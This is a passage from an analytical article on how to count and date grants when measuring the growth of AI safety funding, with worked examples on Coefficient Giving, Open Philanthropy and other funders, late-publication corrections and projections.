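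If Resolution meets the conditions later, the extra money should be spread only over the remaining years. Suppose the term is three years and the full conditional $52 million becomes available after the first. The base provides $36 million a year and the conditional part adds $26 million in each of the last two years, so the yearly amounts are $36 million, $62 million and $62 million. Spreading all $160 million evenly would put $53 million in the first year, when Resolution could count on only $36 million.

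### False rises and falls at the edges

Every spread series is incomplete at both ends. Imagine a funder that awards $30 million every January in three-year grants and never changes its budget. A compiler collects its grants from 2020 to 2024 and spreads them evenly. In millions of dollars, she gets:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year basis | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
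| Spread by month | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The spread series rises and falls without matching changes in the funder's giving. It triples between 2020 and 2022 because the data leave out grants made in 2018 and 2019 that were still running. It then falls by two thirds between 2024 and 2026 because the funder hasn't yet made its next grants.

The worked example has the same problem. After 2023 the total for OpenAI, CSET and CHAI drops 82%, from $13.4 million to $2.4 million, because CSET's original term ended. The drop doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy replaced the money. Coefficient Giving's recent grants will produce another false decline unless the compiler adds renewals. Spread evenly, they come to about $35 million a year for Redwood Research and $23 million a year for Epoch AI, and both amounts fall to zero when the terms end.

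The current year's total is incomplete on either basis, but grants made in its last months will add much more to the award total than to the spread total. A three-year grant of $36 million made in December adds $36 million to that year's award total and only $1 million to its spread total. It also adds $12 million to the next year's spread total, so the future part of a spread series, which leaves out grants not yet made, is a poor forecast.

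A series starting in 2020 should include five-year grants made as early as 2015, because some of that money belongs to its first years. If those records are missing, the compiler should at least leave out the opening years. She should end the main line at the last complete calendar year. She can still publish the amounts already assigned to later years, which help charities see how much support is in place, but she should label them as existing commitments and keep them separate from the line. Adding expected renewals would turn the series into a forecast.

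### Choosing between award-year and spread totals

Counting grants by award year is simple and easy to check. Two people who download the same file and agree on which grants to include will get the same total without guessing how long each grant lasts. The total also records decisions when funders make them. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy decided to support OpenAI for three years, and it planned to wait until the end of that period for a full review of whether to renew. Spreading the money across years makes that decision look like three or four smaller ones.

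Spreading is better for comparing how much money researchers had in different years. Open Philanthropy explained that CSET's first grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment, so most of the money was for later years. Spreading also reduces the effect of a grant's exact date. If Open Philanthropy had approved CSET's money one month earlier, in December 2018, the award-year basis would have moved $55 million into 2018, while monthly spreading would have moved less than $1 million.

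The best basic record is a list of individual awards with columns for the start date, the term and the source of each. Readers can add it up by award year, or change any assumed term they disagree with and recalculate the spread totals. To compare years, compilers should spread each grant evenly across the months of its term, but assume a slow start for large new organisations and correct for early renewals of the largest grants. A three-year moving average is a reasonable substitute when most terms are missing.

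## How incomplete is the most recent year?

Every counting method needs a full list of grants, and the list for the most recent year can easily be missing half the money. On 1 November 2026, the public lists for two Coefficient Giving funds that make AI safety grants showed 88 grants for the year, worth $286.9 million, according to Manifund. Yet Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone.

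Much of the gap comes from three grants missing from the lists: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Adding them brings the total to at least $527 million, 84% more than the listed total.

A total for an unfinished year is too low because some grants that funders have made aren't public yet, and funders have yet to make others. Whoever compiles the total has to correct for each gap separately.

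### Why grants appear late

Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months of making it. One cause of the delay may be that it waits until it has paid the grant. According to its guidance, it prefers recipients not to discuss a grant publicly until payment, when it emails them to confirm that the grant is public. For a nonprofit outside the United States, the legal checks before payment commonly take 45 to 90 days. If Coefficient Giving approves such a grant on 1 November, it may not pay until the end of January, so a tally compiled at New Year would miss the grant.

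The database entry can come even later, because Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant. That doesn't explain why Resolution's grant was missing in November, since Resolution had announced it in July.

Most grants from 2024 went through a slower process. Until mid-2025, Open Philanthropy wrote a page for nearly every grant. Its communications staff drafted the text, the employee who had investigated the grant reviewed it, and sometimes the recipient did too. Backlogs caused further delays.

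Some grants never appear, no matter how long a compiler waits. Coefficient Giving keeps a few private for reasons of safety, privacy or political sensitivity. A larger omission is the grants that Open Philanthropy advised on for donors other than Good Ventures, which the database generally left out (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

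Smaller funders can be slower to publish their grants. The Future of Life Institute published its list of 2025 grants in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, has funded 21 safety projects but hasn't published their award dates or total funding. Manifund could place them in early 2026 only because two universities announced their awards. In the second half of October 2026, EA Funds published seven LTFF grants from the first quarter of the year, at least six months after they were made. They helped raise the LTFF's public total for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million, still less than half the $1.52 million on EA Funds' payout chart.

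### Amounts that change after publication

Published amounts can change too, as they did for CHAI and FAR.AI. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces an entry for a January 2025 grant of £845,790, about $1.04 million, to a programme that trains engineers for AI safety work. The amount changed in May 2025, but the entry omits the earlier figure, so someone compiling totals without an older copy can't tell whether the change raised or lowered the January total.

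### Four figures for 2024

The published figures for Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants range from $28 million to $168 million:

| Published | $ million | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 28 | Technical safety grants then in the public database |
| January 2025 | 63.6 | AI safety grants in the public database, in an overview of the whole field |
| March 2025 | About 50 | Technical safety research projects, according to the funder |
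| September 2026 | 168 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, according to the funder |

The first figure comes from an independent analyst who spent a few hours sorting the grants, mostly by their titles. He left out policy grants and the separate programme through which Open Philanthropy funds much of its training and fieldbuilding. Someone replying from the funder's side called the $28 million a modest underestimate, pointing out that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet.

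The closest comparison is with the roughly $50 million that Berger reported the following March, which suggests that the October count of $28 million captured only 56% of the year's technical grants. If Open Philanthropy had made grants at an even pace, $28 million in ten months would have implied about $34 million for the full year. The other $16 million of Berger's figure must come from late publication, a busy end to the year or differences in how the two sources classified grants.

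The unfinished year and late publication therefore explain at most about $22 million of the $140 million gap between the lowest and highest figures. The other $118 million is the difference between two totals that the funder published after the year had ended. Most of that difference probably reflects the wider scope of the September 2026 figure, which adds security and fieldbuilding. It may also include money from other donors. Plotting $28 million and $168 million on the same line would make a change of definition look like a sixfold increase.

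The January 2025 figure has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is higher than the March figure because it covers more than technical research.

### Did technical funding fall after 2022?

The October analysis also reported that technical funding had fallen from a peak in 2022. Without grants for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, the fall was about 80%. Evaluations made up 68% of the 2024 money, so the other technical grants came to $9 million. A fall of 80% implies a 2022 figure of:

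*$9 million ÷ (1 − 0.80) = $45 million*

A saved copy of the database supports that estimate. It lists about $72 million of grants for 2022 under risks from advanced AI. About $48 million remains after removing grants whose titles indicate policy work and $13.3 million for research at MIT on AI's trends and impacts. The remainder still includes any grants for evaluations.

Technical funding in 2024 ended at about $50 million, so the overall fall largely disappears once the year is complete. Funding for work other than evaluations still fell, but by less than the incomplete data showed. Berger reported that roughly $25 million of the year's technical funding went to benchmarks for AI agents. That left about $25 million for everything else, about 44% less than the $45 million in 2022. The fall would be larger if some of the remaining $25 million also paid for evaluations.

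The 2022 peak also depends heavily on two award dates. In the saved copy, a $14.5 million entry for a group of alignment projects in April and a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research in August add up to $25.2 million, more than half of that year's technical total. The copy gives no term for either. If both were spread evenly over three years from the month of award, only $5.1 million would belong to 2022 and $8.4 million to 2024. The 2022 peak is therefore weak evidence that the work later shrank, though showing that researchers had more money in 2024 would require spreading the grants made in other years too.

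The shift towards evaluations was real, since Open Philanthropy had specifically invited proposals for them. Berger also thought the 2024 pace of technical grantmaking was too slow, and partly blamed difficulty hiring senior staff. The evidence better fits a funder that failed to grow than one that sharply cut its technical budget.

### Correcting for late publication

A compiler can estimate the missing grants by checking how late earlier grants appeared. Insurers use a similar method for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. The steps are:

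1. Save a dated copy of the database every month.
2. For each past award month, add up the grants visible after one month, two months and so on.
3. Divide each of those totals by the total for the same award month in a much later copy. The result is the share visible after that delay.
4. Divide the visible total for each recent month by the share for the same delay.
5. Add up the corrected months.

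The calculation for each month is:

*estimated total = amount visible now ÷ share usually visible after the same delay*

Too few old copies of AI safety funding records are public to measure properly how incomplete the most recent year is. Manifund counted 226 Coefficient Giving grants for 2025 in an earlier bulletin and 232 by mid-October 2026. The earlier count was 97% of the later one, but this doesn't give the share of the money or the reporting delay for each month.

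Anyone can download Manifund's Trace database and start saving copies now. Trace updates its sources on different days, so the compiler should record the date of each source and compare the same sources each time. Trace grew from $2.8 billion at its launch in August to $3.5 billion by November, and some of that increase may be older grants that Manifund had newly found.

The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, and groups months into quarters to keep it short. The compiler has copies from 31 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, and treats the 2024 grants in the second copy as complete:

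| Award quarter | 2024 grants in the 2025 copy | 2024 grants in the 2026 copy | Share visible | 2025 grants in the 2026 copy | Corrected 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 38 | 40 | 95% | 57 | 60 |
| April–June | 45 | 50 | 90% | 54 | 60 |
| July–September | 28 | 40 | 70% | 42 | 60 |
| October–December | 12 | 40 | 30% | 24 | 80 |
| **Year** | 123 | 170 | 72% | 177 | 260 |

The latest copy shows funding growing by 4%, from $170 million to $177 million. After the correction, it grew by 53%. Applying the 72% share to the whole year would give $245 million, which is too low because more of the 2025 money came in the last quarter, and most of that quarter's grants were not yet in the copy.

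The last quarter is also the least certain. If past shares for that quarter ranged from 20% to 40%, its corrected total could be from $60 million to $120 million, and the year's total could be from $240 million to $300 million. A compiler should publish that range.

She can do a simpler check, with no correction, by comparing 2025 grants in the January 2026 copy with 2024 grants in the January 2025 copy. The totals are $177 million and $123 million, which gives growth of 44%. This works only if the funder's publication habits stay about the same.

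### When the correction fails

One large grant late in the year can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the invented funder also awards $60 million in December 2025, so the true total is $320 million. If that grant appears immediately, the visible total for the last quarter rises from $24 million to $84 million. Dividing by 30% gives $280 million for the quarter, and the estimate for the year becomes $460 million, which is $140 million too high. If the grant hasn't appeared, the estimate stays at $260 million, which is $60 million too low.

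The remedy is to set aside grants above a fixed size, such as $20 million, and look for each one in recipients' announcements. The compiler then applies the correction only to the smaller grants and adds the large ones at face value. In the example, this gives the correct total of $260 million plus $60 million. This matters for Coefficient Giving in 2026 because three missing grants alone are worth at least $240 million.

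At the other extreme, the method cannot estimate a year's total when no grants have been recorded yet. In December 2023, an analyst found that EA Funds' database showed $4.8 million in grants from its Global Health and Development Fund for 2022 and none for 2023. After EA Funds updated the database, it showed about $11 million for 2022 and $3.4 million for 2023. Nearly a year after 2022 ended, the database had therefore contained only 44% of that year's money. Dividing the 2023 total of zero by that share, or any other, still gives zero.

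Revisions can also push the visible share above 100%. Coefficient Giving lowered the 2025 total for its second fund from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, so the earlier copy showed 114% of the later total. If the total fell because Coefficient Giving moved grants to another year or fund, a compiler who used that percentage to correct the next year's total would reduce it for no good reason.

Reporting delays for new grants may differ from past delays because Coefficient Giving no longer writes a page for most grants and now makes many more large ones. The correction also cannot account for grants that it permanently keeps out of its database, since they are missing from both the early and late copies.

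Even without these problems, the newest year should count for less in comparisons. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), another tally of several funders, considered the 2025 figures too noisy and too sensitive to when organisations publish, so he compared 2022 with 2024 instead.

### Projecting an unfinished year

Scaling a partial year's total up to twelve months estimates the grants that funders haven't made yet, but it doesn't account for grants they have already made and not yet published.

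In an earlier bulletin, Manifund expected Longview to give about $350 million in 2026. A total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled the increase:

*2 × ($266 million − $89 million) = $354 million*

This assumes that Longview would give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, although a few large donors can make the two halves very different. It also assumes that the June figure covers a full six months. If Longview updated the page at the start of June, the figure would cover only five months and imply $425 million for the year.

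The calculation also requires both figures to cover the same work. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* (2026) describes the $89 million as the total Longview had directed to AI risk since its founding, out of more than $140 million for all its long-term causes. If the June figure covered all of those causes, the increase would be at most $126 million and the projection at most $252 million. Some of the increase could also be older grants that Longview had recently added to its total.

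Manifund has since replaced the projection with $200 million, a figure from Longview's hiring materials. That figure is hard to reconcile with Longview having directed $177 million by June, because Longview would then have needed only $23 million more to reach it.

Extending an average is even less suitable for a funder that gives most of its money at once. SFF's main round, announced on 30 September, now stands at $63.1 million. SFF had only three smaller rounds left, worth an estimated $6 million to $12 million in total, which puts its estimated total for the year at $69 million to $75 million. Extending the average for the first nine months would give $84 million.

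For a growing programme, a full-year projection can instead be too low. BlueDot Impact had given about $9.1 million in 2026 by 1 November, and Manifund projected $11 million for the full year. But BlueDot launched its career transition grants only in May, and its giving rose by $1.18 million in the 17 days before 1 November. If it kept up that pace, it would finish the year at about $13 million. Seventeen days is a short period to project from, though, and the career transition total hadn't changed in the two weeks before those 17 days.

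Projecting from an incomplete database combines both errors. Scaling Coefficient Giving's $286.9 million from ten months to a full year would give $344 million for 2026, about a third of the $1 billion it plans to commit. A compiler should report three amounts: $287 million in the database, at least $240 million in announced grants that the database doesn't yet include, and up to $473 million that Coefficient Giving either hasn't made public or hasn't yet committed.

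## How much do these choices change the apparent growth?

Coefficient Giving's commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Counted in the year of award, commitments grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and were expected to grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026. Spreading the money over two or three years lowers the second figure, usually to between 2.2 and 2.7, and lowers the yearly funding totals much more.

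The 2026 total is still a forecast. Coefficient Giving's newsletters up to mid-November include no newer AI total, and neither does Reid's 30 November announcement, which is about global health. The outlook had already changed a lot during the year. In March, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

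Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026. If the year's total is $1 billion, that will be six times the average for the other eleven months. If those commitments had slipped to January 2027, the 2026 total would be $648 million and growth would be 1.8-fold.

Growth figures are also only meaningful if both years' totals cover the same work. In Berger's letter, technical safety giving alone rose 3.4-fold, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the wider totals include all of that money, the rest grew only 1.6-fold. Comparing the letter's $46 million with the September post's $351 million would give 7.6-fold growth in a year. That comparison would cause a larger error than any of the dating rules below could.

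### Spreading Coefficient Giving's totals

Suppose that half of each year's commitments belongs to the year of the award and half to the next year. In millions of dollars:

*2025: (168 + 351) ÷ 2 = 260*

*2026: (351 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 676*

Under this rule, growth in 2026 is 2.6-fold. The rule fits two-year grants that all start in January. It also fits one-year grants that start evenly through the year, because they have an average of six months left at the end of the year. It is a mild assumption for a funder whose largest grants last two or three years.

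The rule gives no figure for 2024, since that would require the 2023 commitments. A version with three equal yearly shares needs the 2023 total even to calculate 2025, and the 2022 total as well to calculate 2024. Coefficient Giving's post starts in 2024, so the table tries two invented values for 2023. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year basis | 351 | 1,000 | 2.8-fold |
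| Two equal yearly shares | 260 | 676 | 2.6-fold |
| Three equal shares, if 2023 was $50 million | 190 | 506 | 2.7-fold |
| Three equal shares, if 2023 was $150 million | 223 | 506 | 2.3-fold |

Choosing three-year terms halves the 2026 figure but changes the growth multiple by at most a fifth. Splitting each grant equally over three years would show faster growth than counting it all in the year it was awarded only if Coefficient Giving had committed less than about $14 million in 2023, a twelfth of its 2024 total.

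Splitting a grant into equal yearly shares also assigns too much money to the award year. A three-year grant made in August has only 5 of its 36 months in that year. If all of August's $352 million had three-year terms, a monthly split would put $49 million of it in 2026. If it all had one-year terms, the figure would be $147 million.

Three-year grants awarded evenly through the year pay out a sixth of their money in the award year, a third in each of the next two years and a sixth in the fourth. If we assume, for illustration, that commitments were $100 million in both 2022 and 2023, this more realistic schedule lowers the 2026 figure from $506 million to $356 million, and growth from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold.

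### The first twelve months of six grants

The difference in level can be traced to individual grants. The 2026 examples are Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Resolution. For 2025, Longterm Wiki records the three-year grant to expand FAR.AI's research and, in its entry *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, a two-year grant for FAR.AI's events and outreach. It also records two years of support for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, in *MATS Research — General Support*, although the site marks that entry as having failed a source check.

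The table shows each grant divided evenly over its term, in millions of dollars. Resolution's three-year term is an assumption, and its row leaves out the conditional part of the grant.

| Recipient | Award | Committed | Term | First twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | May 2025 | 23.6 | 2 years | 11.8 |
| FAR.AI, field-building | 2025 | 6.7 | 2 years | 3.3 |
| FAR.AI, research | September 2025 | 28.7 | 3 years | 9.6 |
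| Redwood Research | 2026 | More than 70 | 2 years | More than 35 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 68 | 3 years | 22.7 |
| Resolution, base | 2026 | 108 | 3 years (assumed) | 36 |

The three 2026 grants add at least $246 million to that year's award total, but only about $94 million of that covers their first twelve months. When a grant is made late in the year, even less of it falls in that calendar year. FAR.AI's research grant, spread evenly from September 2025, adds $3.2 million in 2025, $9.6 million in each of the next two years and $6.4 million in 2028. This schedule fits the plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which extend to 2028.

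Epoch AI's own records can be used to check the even split. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 of general support from Coefficient Giving for October 2026. Three such payments would total $68.2 million, so this looks like the first of three yearly instalments. A compiler who entered both the $68 million reported by the funder and the $22.7 million reported by the recipient would count about $91 million.

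Epoch AI's apparent growth also depends heavily on which record the compiler uses. Its page lists $8.57 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and two smaller grants in 2026, worth $3.34 million together. Adding the full $68 million to the 2026 total gives 8.3-fold growth. Adding only the October instalment gives threefold growth, which is close to Coefficient Giving's description of Epoch AI as roughly tripling its capacity. The match is partly coincidence, because most of an instalment received in October pays for the following year, and the 2025 money may have covered more or less than twelve months.

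Comparing whole grants can also make growth look too small. Coefficient Giving says its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI is more than double its support over the previous four years. That earlier support therefore totaled less than $34 million and averaged less than $8.5 million a year. The renewal provides $22.7 million a year, so yearly support rose at least 2.7-fold.

### When spreading leaves growth unchanged

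If commitments grow at a constant rate, spreading them evenly lowers the level but not the growth rate. Suppose that commitments multiply by *g* every year and that every grant covers *n* years in equal shares. The total for a year then combines a share of that year's commitments with shares of the smaller commitments of earlier years:

*spread total = commitments × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gⁿ⁻¹) ÷ n*

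Everything after the word "commitments" is the same each year, so the spread total also multiplies by *g*. With yearly doubling and three-year terms, the calculation is:

*(1 + ½ + ¼) ÷ 3 = 0.58*

For example, suppose commitments are $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million in successive years, and each is spread evenly over three years, starting in the year it is made. The spread totals are $233 million in the third year and $467 million in the fourth. Each is 58% of that year's commitments, but the spread total doubles between those years, just as commitments do.

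The faster the growth and the longer the terms, the further the spread total falls below commitments:

| Yearly growth in commitments | 2-year terms | 3-year terms | 5-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 92% | 84% | 72% |
| Doubling | 75% | 58% | 39% |
| Tripling | 67% | 48% | 30% |

Switching methods partway through a series is therefore risky. Suppose a funder makes only three-year grants and doubles the amount it awards every year. If a compiler counts grants in full in the year of award until 2025, then from 2026 spreads all grants, including earlier ones, evenly over their three years, the series would show growth of 17% in 2026 instead of 100%. The opposite switch would show growth of 243%.

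### When growth speeds up or slows down

Coefficient Giving's growth was not constant. Its commitments grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, and spreading mixes the two rates. With two equal shares, growth in the spread total is an average of the latest two growth multiples, weighted by the commitments they started from:

*growth in 2026 = (351 × 2.85 + 168 × 2.09) ÷ (351 + 168) = 2.60*

Spreading commitments over several years therefore understates their growth while it is speeding up and overstates it once it slows. If Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, the award-year total would fall by 30%. If each commitment were split into two equal yearly shares, the total would rise by 26%, from $676 million to $850 million. With three shares, it would rise by 35%.

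Both changes would be real. Funders would offer less new money, but existing recipients would have more to spend than the year before because the large grants of 2026 would still be running.

### When terms get longer

A funder can also appear to grow because it makes longer grants. Imagine one that gives $10 million a year to three labs, in equal one-year grants. In the third year it starts making three-year grants instead, without changing what each lab gets per year. It could switch all three labs at once or one lab each year. In millions of dollars:

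| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year basis, all at once | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Award-year basis, one lab each year | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread basis, either way | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the funder switches every lab at once, its award total triples and then falls to zero. The gradual switch is harder to spot because the funder appears to increase its giving by two thirds and then cut back over the next two years.

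Coefficient Giving's average grant term may well have lengthened in 2026. Its technical safety team spread $157 million over more than 200 grants in 2025, an average of less than $0.8 million each. In 2026, Resolution's $160 million grant alone exceeded that 2025 total. Very large grants usually last several years, so a larger share of the 2026 money probably belongs to later years.

A compiler can adjust for this roughly by comparing how much support the grants provide per year:

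*growth in yearly support = growth in commitments ÷ growth in average term*

If the average term rose from 18 months to two years, commitments growth of 2.85-fold would mean growth of 2.1-fold in yearly support.

In the extreme case where every 2025 grant lasted one year and every 2026 grant lasted three, yearly support would fall slightly, from $351 million to $333 million. But some 2025 grants, worth $84.6 million in total, lasted more than one year. These were the grants to MATS and FAR.AI and a three-year grant to BlueDot Impact. Spreading them over their terms lowers yearly support from the 2025 grants to about $300 million. Yearly support then rises by 11%, even if every 2026 grant lasts three years.

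The actual increase was almost certainly much larger, because Redwood's grant covers two years and many smaller grants probably cover one. But without the terms of the remaining grants, no one outside Coefficient Giving can tell whether yearly support grew by half, doubled or nearly tripled in 2026.

### The first and last years of an average

A longer period does not solve the problem if the average depends on only two years. The usual formula for average yearly growth is:

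*average growth = (last year ÷ first year)^(1 ÷ number of steps) − 1*

The online overview of AI safety funding had award-year totals of $43.2 million for 2017, $4.3 million for 2018 and $118.7 million for 2022. Starting in 2017 gives average growth of 22% a year, and starting in 2018 gives 129%. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of the totals uses every year, but it barely helps if the series is this uneven. Averaging each year with the two before it helps much more:

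| Average yearly growth to 2022 | Starting in 2017 | Starting in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Award-year totals, first and last years only | 22% | 129% |
| Award-year totals, trend line | 45% | 101% |
| Three-year averages, first and last years only | 35% | 44% |
| Three-year averages, trend line | 36% | 40% |

The choice of years matters even more for a single recipient. Open Philanthropy made four grants worth $9.42 million to Redwood Research in 2021. It gave $10.7 million in August 2022 and another $5.3 million, which Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) dates to June 2023. TNW reports another $36.6 million in November 2025, and the grant of more than $70 million came in 2026.

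From 2021 to 2026, these awards grew by an average of 49% a year. From 2023 to 2026 the average was 136%, but from 2021 to 2023 the awards shrank by an average of 25% a year. A growth rate starting in 2024 can't be calculated, because none of these awards dates from that year.

Even the last figure in this series is uncertain. The November 2025 award is about half of $73 million, so the "more than $70 million" for two years might include it. It is unclear from Coefficient Giving's post whether it does. If it does, only about $33 million belongs to 2026, and average growth since 2021 falls to 29% a year.

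Assuming the wrong grant length can reverse a trend. If Open Philanthropy's two largest technical safety entries for 2022 are spread over three years, their combined total rises from $5.1 million in 2022 to $8.4 million in 2024. But one of them, $10.7 million for Redwood, was for only 18 months. With that length alone corrected, the total falls from $6.6 million in 2022 to $5.4 million in 2024.

### The rise since 2024

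Coefficient Giving's commitments rise about sixfold from 2024 to 2026 if its 2026 commitments reach $1 billion. No plausible dating rule removes that increase. If each commitment is split equally between the year it was made and the next, the 2026 total is at least twice the 2024 total unless Coefficient Giving committed more than $507 million in 2023, three times what it committed in 2024. If each commitment is split equally over three years, the total still at least doubles unless Coefficient Giving committed more than $591 million in 2022 and 2023 combined.

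Longer grant terms cannot explain all of the increase either. Even if every 2024 grant lasted one year and every 2026 grant lasted three years, yearly support would still nearly double, from $168 million to $333 million.

The conclusion holds without the forecast. Adding recently announced grants to the incomplete public lists that Manifund compiled gives at least $527 million for 2026, or $475 million without the conditional part of Resolution's grant. The lower figure is 2.8 times the 2024 total, or 2.6 times if the new Redwood sum turns out to include the November 2025 award.

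Berger's own figure for all of Coefficient Giving's causes also implies a large rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI forecast. According to TNW, he expected the organisation to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. The other $1 billion would have to cover more than $150 million for biosecurity as well as several other causes, leaving at most about $850 million for AI safety. He may have been rounding, or counting payments where the AI forecast counts commitments. Even $850 million would be five times the 2024 commitments, but only 2.4 times those of 2025.
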